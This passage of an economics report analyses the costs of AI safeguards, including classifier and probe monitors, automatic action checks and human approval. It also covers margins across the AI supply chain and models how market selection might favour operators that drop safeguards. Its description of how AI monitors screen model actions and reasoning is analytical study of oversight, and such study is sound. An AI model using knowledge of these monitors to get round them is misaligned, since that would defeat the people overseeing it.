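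Other costs arise once per deployment, no matter who trained the model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company prepared its coding agent for a change in which an automatic check replaced the user's approval of each action. Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, commissioned tests from two outside firms and analysed real sessions. The cost of this work does not depend on how many actions the agent later takes.

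The other costs recur on every task, and published figures for them vary enormously. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first can double the cost of inference. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers that use the calculations the main model has already made. Their best probes roughly matched a language model at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones produced fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost.

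Anthropic made a similar change to the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The version it described in 2025 added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the replacement adds about 1 per cent, because a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold saving over running its full classifier on every exchange. Anthropic uses the same design for its coding agent, where a filter that produces a single token checks each action and only flagged actions get a longer review.

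Mistaken refusals also cost operators money, since a customer who gets no answer doesn't pay for one. Anthropic's first filters raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, and the new system refuses 0.05 per cent of them. Even small refusal rates matter when an agent makes many calls per task. If each of twenty calls carried an independent 0.38 per cent risk of a mistaken refusal, about 7 per cent of tasks would include at least one. At 0.05 per cent, 1 per cent would.

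Researchers' prototypes for guarding agents tend to add more overhead than these filters. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its checks took 7 per cent of total task time and about 825 tokens per task. The system in *TraceGrant* (2026), which keeps a running record of the agent's permissions, raised token use by 25 per cent on one set of tests and 37 per cent on another. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guard that sends risky plans back to the agent for revision, which raised the average step time from 1.9 seconds to 7. Percentages of time and tokens aren't comparable, and an operator would care about whichever increase its customers notice.

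The large falls in cost are in screening for narrow categories of harm, where a cheap first check can rule out nearly everything. OpenAI's 20 per cent pays for a much broader system, which reads the model's reasoning as it works. Some of the cost of such monitoring never appears as a safety expense. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing. An operator that chose the smaller model because it is easier to monitor would see the extra cost only as a higher token bill.

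Human approval is the most expensive safeguard per action, and it may be less effective than an automatic check. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, while the automatic check stopped 89 per cent. Business customers who adopted the check also completed about 25 per cent more code changes, though keener users may have adopted it first. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. If they hold elsewhere, replacing habitual human approval with an automatic check makes an agent safer and cheaper to use. Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for the extra tokens the check uses, so it bears that cost itself.

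### A support agent in figures

A hypothetical operator charges $1.00 for each complaint its agent resolves, and the agent resolves 70 per cent of conversations. Each conversation uses 21 cents of tokens and 7 cents of tools and hosting. Staff review 14 per cent of conversations at 50 cents each, which adds an average of 7 cents per conversation. Dividing the 35-cent total by the 70 per cent resolution rate gives a cost of 50 cents per resolved complaint.

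| Cost | Cents per conversation | Cents per resolved complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 21 | 30 |
| Tools and hosting | 7 | 10 |
| Human review | 7 | 10 |
| Support for business customers | | 15 |
| Winning customers | | 20 |
| Safeguards on every task | 1.4 | 2 |
| Fixed safeguards | | 3 |
| **Total** | | **90** |

The operator spends $20,000 to win a typical shop, which brings it 100,000 resolved complaints, so the sales cost is 20 cents per resolved complaint. The per-task safeguards are automatic checks, which cost 0.4 cents per conversation, and human approval of unusually large refunds, which come up in 2 per cent of conversations and cost 50 cents of staff time each. The fixed safeguards are testing and audits, which cost $300,000 a year, spread over 10 million resolved complaints. The price of tokens includes the developer's own safety work.

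This leaves a profit of 10 cents. Tokens are a third of the total cost, so if their price halved and nothing else changed, the cost of a resolved complaint would fall by 15 cents, to 75. Safeguards cost 5 cents. If an operator dropped them all without affecting its sales or success rate, it would make 15 cents instead of 10, or it could charge 95 cents and still make 10.

How a safeguard is built can matter as much as whether to have one. A safeguard that added 23.7 per cent to this agent's token costs would take 7 cents per resolved complaint, most of the profit, while one that added 1 per cent would take 0.3 cents.

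Volume matters as well, because the fixed part of the safety bill shrinks with every extra sale:

safety cost per resolved complaint = fixed safety spending / resolved complaints + safeguards on every task

At 100 million resolved complaints a year, the $300,000 for tests and audits comes to 0.3 cents per complaint, and all the safeguards together cost 2.3 cents. At 1 million, the safeguards cost 32 cents per complaint. If the smaller operator's other costs per complaint were the same, it would spend $1.17 to earn $1.00. It would need to resolve about 2.3 million complaints a year to break even with the same tests and audits. At 1 million, it could spend only $130,000 on tests and audits without losing money.

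## Which firms keep the profit

The operator in that example keeps 10 cents of each dollar and spends 30 cents on tokens. The 30 cents goes to a model developer, which pays part of it to a cloud company for the use of processors that the cloud company bought from a chip maker. Competition could force one of these firms to charge little more than its costs while another makes large profits, so the claim about thin margins needs to be tested for each type of firm.

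### When competition brings prices down to cost

Suppose two companies host the same open-weight model at the same speed, and each spends 20 cents to produce a million tokens. If one charges 30 cents, the other can take its customers by charging 29. The first then has a reason to charge 28, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is near 20 cents. In this textbook case, known as Bertrand competition, two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

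The result assumes that customers see no difference between the sellers and can switch at no cost. In practice, a customer that trusts one model with its code may pay extra to keep using that model, and a customer whose software depends on one supplier may find switching too expensive. The result also assumes that each seller could serve every customer, which isn't true when processors are scarce.

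Training costs keep prices up in another way. A developer that spends $5 billion on training a model, and then sells tokens for what they cost to produce, never gets the $5 billion back. Developers will therefore drop out, or never enter, until the remaining ones can charge enough to cover training as well. Roughly:

number of developers a market can support = yearly gross profit of all developers / yearly cost of keeping up with the best models

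If developers together earn a gross profit of $100 billion a year and each must spend $20 billion a year on training to stay competitive, the market can support five of them. If a price war halves the gross profit, it can support two or three. Each remaining developer might have a gross margin of 80 per cent and still earn no more than a normal return, because training uses up the rest of its gross profit. A high gross margin is therefore consistent with prices falling to cost, provided "cost" includes training.

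Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analysed this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described fierce competition among the leading developers, but argued that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. They worried mainly that the market might tip towards one firm and that large firms might come to control several stages of the chain. The OECD was more tentative in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024). It thought it was too early to say how competition would develop, and named access to data and computing power, and links between stages, as risks.

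### Ninety providers and ten closed developers

A year later, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provided evidence on what customers buy. The researchers collected prices and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models, and checked many of their findings against records of companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter's users are mostly young technology firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent use, so its market shares don't describe the whole industry.

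The number of inference providers in the data rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers host open-weight models, and some of the most popular of these models have more than 20 providers each. The number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April 2025 onwards. Anyone with enough processors can host an open-weight model, but a new closed-model developer must first train a model that people will pay for.

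Even hosts of the same open model charged very different prices. Some of the difference reflects speed, since 14 per cent of the hosts' daily offers were more than five times as fast as the slowest offer for the same model. But hosts still competed on price. In an average week, prices changed on 10.5 per cent of the tokens customers bought from open models, against 0.9 per cent for closed ones. Closed developers mostly kept a model at its launch price until they replaced it, so OpenAI's 80 per cent cut to Luna's price in July 2026 looks like a change in behaviour.

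Open models were about 87 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet closed models kept most of the business. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models consistently had less than 30 per cent of tokens, but in their weekly data the share rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then returned to 25 per cent in December. They attribute the later fall to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, so closed developers won back some business by competing on price.

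Closed developers may be able to charge more than hosts of open models because benchmarks miss abilities that matter in real work, or because customers pay for a familiar brand, privacy and support. The first advantage would disappear if open models caught up, but the second might remain.

Leads don't last long. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of its traffic that month, up from about 30 per cent in September. None of them had been released in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point during the year. These changes make it unlikely that the market has already tipped towards one firm, although a year of OpenRouter data can't rule out tipping later.

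Customers switched models more often than they switched developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other developers' models lost very little use.

### How readily customers switch

Demirer and colleagues also compared companies hosting the same open model on the same day and estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11, meaning that customers buy about 1.11 per cent less when the price rises by 1 per cent. A host that cuts its price by 10 per cent would sell about 12 per cent more tokens and take about 1 per cent more revenue, so its profit would fall unless the extra tokens cost almost nothing to produce.

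That response is surprisingly weak for a product that 20 other companies may be selling. In standard economic theory, a seller facing a fixed elasticity earns the most when its gross margin equals one divided by the absolute value of the elasticity. Here that would be 90 per cent, which is implausible for companies hosting models that anyone can download. The most likely explanation is that the estimate measures reactions over days, while customers take weeks or months to move. The estimate may also partly reflect OpenRouter's routing software, which considers price when choosing a host for the customer.

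Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity to be much smaller for the market as a whole, because customers can switch hosts more easily than they can stop using AI. If the market-wide elasticity is below 1, a price cut by every developer at once reduces their total revenue in the short run. Lower prices could still raise total spending over several years.

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But most of these firms gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of the others as experimentation. This concentration could reflect high switching costs or a clear favourite. It is weak evidence of loyalty to a developer, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

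Measures of concentration depend heavily on how one defines the market. Du's estimate of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for sellers of inference is nearly twice Akimitsu's for use of the leading models. Demirer and colleagues calculated the index separately for each kind of task on OpenRouter in 2025 and got between 3,000 and 5,000 for many, including programming and health. So a developer with a modest share of all tokens can face only one or two serious rivals for a particular task.

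Translation was the most concentrated task, at nearly 8,000. It was also one of the cheapest, with customers paying an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation (work that helps websites rank higher in search results). Many models can translate, so the leader can't charge much even with most of the traffic. The threat of new sellers entering seems to affect prices here more than the number of existing sellers does.

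### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed accounts of any large model developer. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its gross margin was therefore about 85 per cent, which means it sells tokens for more than they cost to produce.

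In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. That was about 70 per cent of its gross profit, before counting any salaries.

Anthropic also reports how much revenue it earns for each dollar it spends on computing, including training. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts the figure at about 40 cents in early 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, a margin of 8 per cent.

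A quarter later it was losing money again. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and some charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent. (Mowshowitz's earlier figure of 11 per cent predates the amended accounts.)

Price competition explains only a small part of this. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters, or 3 to 4 per cent of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The operating loss was about the same size, so Anthropic would have roughly broken even if it had sold as much at the old prices.

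Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing, which attributes the loss mainly to two larger items. One is a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The other is $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of Anthropic's long-term contracts. The filing doesn't give a single percentage for this premium. If it was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, nearly three times the revenue it lost to price cuts. In that case, more of its profit went to owners of scarce processors than to customers.

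Lorica gives another reason why Anthropic can't easily turn its gross margin into profit. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, so if it cut research to raise its operating margin, rivals could overtake it within months. This also affects the claim about slack, because a developer that must spend nearly $10 billion on research in six months to keep its customers can't safely divert that money to other things, such as safety.

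Some rivals may also be using Anthropic's models to catch up. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for between 5 and 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Outside experts told Axios, which published the article, that much of this revenue probably came from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions.

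### Computing bought years ahead

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it uses today. Its first filing, on 26 October, described individual contracts but left the overall total blank, so journalists added them up in different ways. Tully got $630 billion, Fried quotes $637 billion, and Kahn estimated as much as $750 billion, including deals to lease chips.

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November listed about $895.4 billion in commitments for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total excluded another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half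 is due before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, more than the $67.8 billion it would take in if quarterly revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it needs to keep growing fast to make a profit.

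Anthropic's customers haven't made matching commitments. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that in June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

This mismatch could produce the predicted price war. Once Anthropic has to pay for processors whether or not it uses them, leaving them idle saves very little. If demand fell short, Anthropic would do better to sell at almost any price than not to sell, and so would rivals with similar contracts. Prices could then fall well below the full cost of computing and stay there until contracts expired or some developers failed.

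Anthropic has some protection. Either side can cancel its largest arrangement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for a slow-growth case that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. It also offers business customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year minimum payments, which make its revenue safer.

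### OpenAI, the clouds and the chip makers

OpenAI is much further from profit. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The loss grew by $800 million from the previous quarter, but revenue rose by almost half, so the margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent.

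The two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, points out. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its margins smaller than OpenAI's method would, but this can't explain a gap of more than 100 percentage points between the companies' margins. OpenAI's loss also doesn't prove that it sells tokens at cost, because the loss includes research spending.

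Much of the money that developers lose becomes revenue for cloud companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it bears some of the losses that its charges help cause.

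Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it. They also collect a fee on sales through their online marketplaces, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. They profit from Anthropic's sales whichever of its models customers choose, and would also profit from a rival's sales if the rival rented processors from them.

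Amazon Web Services and Nvidia report much larger profits than the developers. In 2024 Amazon Web Services had an operating margin of about 37 per cent on sales of $107.6 billion. That margin covers all its services, including storage and databases, not just AI. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had an operating margin of about 62 per cent and a gross margin of 75 per cent on revenue of $130.5 billion. Its operating margin is calculated after research spending, so the contrast with Anthropic's 8 per cent doesn't come from leaving out the cost of new products.

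Both sets of accounts predate the price cuts of 2026, but Phillips described rising rents for processors, which suggests that demand for chips did not fall along with token prices. When developers compete by training larger models and letting agents work longer, they buy more computing even as they charge less per token, so a price war among them can be very good for their suppliers.

That could change if developers build alternatives. Anthropic has begun buying chips for data centres that other companies run for it, which would cut out some of the cloud providers' profit. But it would still have to buy the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, which threatens Nvidia more directly. All of these suppliers would suffer if developers couldn't pay for the capacity they have ordered.

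### Firms that rent their models

Most independent agent operators keep their accounts private. Fin is a partial exception, since its recovery from early losses is public. Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in such companies, reported in *The State of AI 2025* that the fastest-growing AI start-ups had gross margins of about 25 per cent, while a steadier group had about 60 per cent. The fastest growers' low margins could mean that competition is fierce, or that they are keeping prices low to win customers.

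Operators of coding agents are probably more exposed to pressure on their margins than customer-support firms. They need the newest models, and the companies that set the prices of those models also sell competing products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In the worked example, an operator spends 30 cents of each dollar of sales on tokens and 60 cents on everything else, which leaves it 10 cents. If the developer earns a gross margin of 85 per cent on those tokens, it spends 4.5 cents producing them. A developer selling the same agent directly would therefore have costs of 64.5 cents and keep 35.5 cents, though it would have to pay for its research out of that.

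The developer could take over the sale by charging 90 cents, leaving the operator with no profit. But it would earn 25.5 cents, the same as it already earns from the tokens when the operator makes the sale. The developer comes out ahead only if the lower price attracts enough new business, or if the operator was about to switch to another supplier.

Operators can rent or adapt open-weight models. If an open model did the work as well with the same number of tokens, at the 87 per cent discount that Demirer and colleagues measured, the operator's token bill would fall from 30 cents to about 4, and its profit would rise from 10 cents to 36. A developer that expected this might cut its token price or start selling agents itself. The operator's bargaining position therefore depends heavily on how good open models are at its job and how hard it would be to switch to one.

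The operator keeps that saving only until rivals make the same change and undercut it. This might take longer if a rival would have to repeat work such as connecting the agent to a shop's order records or training it on years of past complaints. Salesforce has another advantage because it already sells many businesses the software that holds those records. An independent operator whose agent is a set of instructions and a rented model has little to stop customers from leaving.

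The claim that competition leaves thin margins fits the available figures best for hosts of open models and for operators whose agents are easy to replace. It fits badly for cloud companies and chip makers. Developers of closed models are harder to classify because they sell tokens for far more than it costs to serve them, but spend most or all of the difference on staying competitive.

| Layer | Rivals | Margin | Source of pricing power | What could remove it |
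|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | One dominant designer, with near-monopolies among its suppliers | Nvidia: 62% operating (year to January 2025) | Better chips and scarce manufacturing capacity | Chips designed by cloud companies, or weaker demand for computing |
| Clouds | Three large companies and several newer ones | Amazon Web Services: 37% operating (2024) | Scarce capacity, long contracts and marketplace fees | A glut of processors, or developers equipping their own data centres |
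| Closed-model developers | Ten on OpenRouter (December 2025) | Anthropic: 85% gross (first half of 2026), 8% then −3% operating (second and third quarters). OpenAI: −109% adjusted operating (third quarter) | More capable models and customers who stay with one developer | Open models catching up, or a price war to fill unused capacity |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Most of the 90 inference providers on OpenRouter (December 2025) | Mostly unpublished, probably thin | Speed and reliability | Any new host with enough processors |
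| Independent agent operators | Many, with no reliable count | Fin: −22% gross expected at launch, later typical of software. AI start-ups: about 25% to 60% gross (2025) | Links to customers' records and data from past work | Developers selling agents directly, or agents that are easy to swap |

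## How a market selects among operators with different costs

Two operators can rent the same model, sell the same support agent at the same price and still earn different margins if one pays for safeguards that the other leaves out. If the argument is right, the careful operator will then lose market share. Economists have debated a general version of this prediction, called market selection, for decades.

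### Selection without intent

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers can't know in advance which decision will earn the most. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though the travellers didn't know where the petrol was. Firms need profit as the travellers need petrol, so only those that make money stay in business, whatever their managers were thinking.

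Another of Alchian's examples is closer to the case of safeguards. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells a researcher that the firm has not changed its workforce. Firms that already happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and survive more often, so the average amount of labour per unit of capital falls among the surviving firms. Similarly, every operator could truthfully deny cutting its safety spending while the industry's average fell, because the operators that never spent much had grown.

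Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the selection argument, quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002). He argued that a business whose habits happen to maximise its returns will gain the resources to expand, while others shrink unless outsiders keep them going. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson, 1982) turned the idea into a theory of how industries develop. In this theory, firms follow habitual decision rules, search for better ones and expand out of their own earnings, so profitable rules gradually displace the rest.

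A market can select among operators only if they differ, their practices persist, and profitable practices spread through growth, imitation or the exit of other firms. If every operator has the same safeguards, one can take another's customers without any effect on safety. If operators change their safeguards every few months, a firm that grew by being careless this year may be careful next year. Foss (2006) makes a related point in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, that selection among firms requires them to adjust slowly. Firms that adjusted instantly and perfectly would all have the best practice already. If a careless operator keeps its price unchanged, pays its extra profit to shareholders and attracts no imitators, its owners get richer but its practice doesn't spread.

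Imitation can change how operators behave much faster than the growth of successful operators can. An operator may need years to win a rival's customers, but it could copy that rival in an afternoon by switching off a check on refunds. Safeguards could therefore disappear without careful operators losing any market share. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, since nobody can be sure what caused the success. So operators might also copy a market leader's safeguards, even if those had nothing to do with its lead.

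### How fast shares change

Suppose the market has two types of operator, careful and careless. Let s be the careless operators' share of sales, and let Δ be their yearly growth rate minus that of the careful ones. Then the careless share changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s)Δ

The term s(1 − s) is largest when the market is evenly split and close to zero when either type is rare, so a new practice spreads slowly at first. The ratio of careless to careful sales, s/(1 − s), simply grows at the rate Δ. The time needed to get from one share to another is therefore

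years = ln(final ratio / initial ratio) / Δ

When the careless share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the ratio goes from 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the rise takes about 2.2/Δ years.

The support agent in the earlier example costs 90 cents per resolved complaint, including 5 cents for safeguards, and sells for $1.00. A rival drops the safeguards, keeps the same price and success rate, and makes 15 cents per complaint instead of 10. If both firms reinvest all their profit, and a dollar of capital supports a dollar of annual sales, the rival grows at 15 per cent a year and the careful operator at 10 per cent. Δ is 0.05, and the rival takes about 44 years to go from 50 to 90 per cent of the market. Starting from 1 per cent, it would first need 92 years to reach half. Over the 44 years, the careful operator's sales grow more than 60-fold, but its market share falls from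 50 to 10 per cent because the rival grows faster.

A dollar of capital per dollar of sales is a convenient guess, since an operator that rents its model owns little equipment and grows mainly by paying to win customers. In the example, winning a shop costs $20,000 and brings in 100,000 complaints, or 25,000 a year if the shop stays for four years. At 10 million complaints a year, dropping the safeguards saves $500,000, enough to win 25 extra shops that together bring in 625,000 complaints a year. That adds about 6 percentage points to growth, close to the 5 in the simpler calculation, and the rival needs 35 years instead of 44.

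Now suppose the rival uses the 5 cents to cut its price to 95 cents. It makes 10 cents per complaint, the same as the careful operator, so any difference in growth has to come from customers. If they respond strongly enough for Δ to be 0.5, the rival goes from 50 to 90 per cent of the market in about 4.4 years. That is ten times as fast as when it reinvests the same 5 cents, because a customer who switches to save 5 cents brings the rival 95 cents of revenue, while reinvestment adds only the growth that 5 cents can buy.

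How customers respond to a price difference therefore matters far more than what the careless firm does with its extra profit. A Δ of 0.5 is a strong response, because in a market of constant size about a quarter of the careful operator's customers would have to leave in the first year over a 5 per cent price difference. In a growing market it could happen without anyone leaving. If the number of complaints that agents handle doubles in a year and the cheaper operator gets three quarters of the new business, its share rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, about what a Δ of 0.5 produces.

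The available evidence on inference suggests a weaker response, at least in the short run. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11 for companies hosting the same open model. At that elasticity, a 5 per cent price cut would raise the rival's sales by about 6 per cent, and its share would go from 50 to 51.4 per cent and stay there. But the estimate probably doesn't capture slower reactions, and a shop may take a year to reconsider its choice of support agent.

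The same equation can include imitation if s is the share of sales made without safeguards. If careful operators copy careless ones more often as careless ones become more common, at a yearly rate of 0.2 times s, imitation adds 0.2 to Δ. With the 0.05 from reinvestment, Δ is 0.25, and the time falls from 44 years to just under nine.

### Thin margins and slack

The equation doesn't include the level of profit. If the price of a resolved complaint were $1.50, the careful operator would make 60 cents and its rival 65. The rival would still have 5 cents more to reinvest, and Δ would still be 0.05. So selection doesn't require thin margins. Wide margins could even speed it up, because the rival could cut its price further and still make a profit.

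Thin margins alone don't make a market select against operators with costly safeguards. Two operators that each make 1 cent per complaint will grow at the same rate if they have the same safeguards. Operators with different safeguards may also grow at similar rates if customers don't compare prices and neither firm's owners reinvest.

Thin margins affect how a careful operator can respond to a cheaper rival. If the rival charges 95 cents, the careful operator can match the price, giving customers no reason to leave, and make 5 cents per complaint instead of 10. If the rival charges 85 cents, its break-even price, the careful operator loses 5 cents per complaint by matching it, or $500,000 a year on 10 million complaints. A $5 million reserve would cover those losses for ten years. With no reserve, the operator has to drop the safeguards, charge more than its rival or close.

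Slack slows selection without removing the difference in costs. It gives the careful operator time, during which the safeguards may become cheaper or the rival may run out of money.

In Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and whether it makes one depends on its actual rivals. He compared this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. A careful operator is safe from rivals that waste 5 cents on something else, but not from a new rival that wastes nothing, so its safety also depends on how hard it is to enter the market.

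### What weakens selection

An owner's patience can offset a lower return. In the main model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, each firm has one owner, who can't invest anywhere else and decides each year how much to take out of the business. In the simplest version, the owner reinvests a fixed fraction of revenue, which is higher for more patient owners. Capital then grows by a factor of

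fraction reinvested × revenue per dollar invested

Suppose the careful operator turns a dollar into $1.10 over a year and its owner reinvests 98 per cent of that. The rival turns a dollar into $1.15, but its owner reinvests only 93 per cent. The careful firm grows by 7.8 per cent a year and the rival by 7.0 per cent, so the careful firm gains market share despite its lower profit. Blume and Easley prove that selection by retained earnings reliably favours the more profitable of two firms only if their owners are equally patient.

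Founder control matters for the same reason. A founder with most of the votes can accept a lower return for years, even if outside shareholders want a higher one. But this control equally protects a founder who would rather spend the money on growth.

Outside funding lets a firm grow without making a profit, so it protects whichever firms investors choose to back, careful or careless. At current sales, the money that Fin's rival Sierra is raising would pay for a safeguard costing 5 per cent of revenue for more than 80 years. The same amount could also let a careless operator sell below cost and take customers from careful ones much faster than its own earnings would allow.

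Revenue from other products has a similar effect. Salesforce could run Fin at no profit for years if Fin kept businesses paying for Salesforce's customer-records software. A careful agent could survive inside such a company without covering its own costs. Having to match the subsidised price would hurt an independent operator, however careful it was.

Differences in what customers want can stop selection altogether. Blume and Easley describe two firms that are each the only producer of some good. Neither can drive out the other, however badly one is run, because as a firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again. Agent operators rarely have a product that nobody else could make, but differences in demand could plausibly still limit selection. If 30 per cent of shops refuse to buy an agent without safeguards, operators without them can't win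 more than 70 per cent of shops, even if all the others choose on price.

Selection also takes time, and conditions in this market change quickly. Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests, for instance, became far cheaper to run in a single new version. If the 5-cent cost difference between our two operators lasts two years before safeguards become almost free, reinvestment raises the careless operator's market share from 50 to 52.5 per cent, while a strong customer response raises it to 73 per cent. A short-lived cost advantage can therefore do lasting damage to careful operators only if customers react quickly.

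Over short periods, luck can hide a small difference in growth. Suppose chance typically moves each operator's yearly growth rate up or down by 30 percentage points. The safeguards would then take about 70 years to affect the two firms' relative size more than luck does if Δ is 0.05, and about nine months if Δ is 0.5.

Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that chance alone can produce long survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. The long success of a few firms is therefore poor evidence that their practices caused it, whether they are careful or careless operators.

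### Why survivors need not maximise profit

Winter and Nelson's result is clean partly because they assume fixed prices and give all firms access to the same technology, according to *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley's (2007) survey of this research. With these simplifications, one type of firm is the most profitable whatever the others do, and it takes over.

When prices respond to output, less efficient firms can drive out more efficient ones. In one of Blume and Easley's examples from 2002, four firms turn the same input into different mixtures of two goods. The first two specialise, and together they could make more of both goods than the other two from the same input. But customers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions. When one specialist has too much capital, it overproduces its good, the price collapses and the firm takes a large loss. The next year the other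 specialist overproduces. If customers are unwilling enough to change the proportions they buy, these swings leave only the two inefficient firms. Even a new efficient firm that starts with a third of the market's capital loses it all.

This example works only if customers are unusual and no investors move money between firms, so it is unlikely to describe support agents. But it does show that competition doesn't necessarily leave the most efficient firms in business.

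Uncertainty is a more relevant complication. Blume and Easley's survey describes a result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose profits vary randomly. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out any reserves above a certain level. Sooner or later a run of losses uses up the rest, and the firm goes bankrupt. A firm that wanted to survive as long as possible would keep more in reserve.

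In 2002 Blume and Easley conjectured that, under uncertainty, selection would favour firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, a measure that penalises large losses heavily. Suppose a careful operator uses a safeguard against rare disasters and earns 10 per cent a year, while a careless operator goes without it and earns 15 per cent, but has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that destroys 95 per cent of its capital. The careless operator's expected return is still about 12.8 per cent, so a firm that maximised expected profit would drop the safeguard. But the careless operator's long-run growth rate, averaged over good years and accidents, is only about 8.3 per cent, so the careful operator eventually overtakes it.

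"Eventually" could mean decades, which seriously limits this result. After 20 years, two in three careless operators would still not have had an accident and would be well ahead of the careful one. The example also assumes that the operator bears the loss. An accident that harms only outsiders leaves the careless operator's capital intact and gives the careful operator no advantage.

Investors who understood these odds could speed things up by refusing to fund careless operators. Whether these investors will have most of the money depends on how the market selects among investors. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) found that, among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately prosper and those who don't lose their wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) found that this holds more generally when markets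 are complete, meaning that investors can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. An investor who thinks an accident is impossible will gladly sell claims that pay out if one happens, and will lose heavily when it does.

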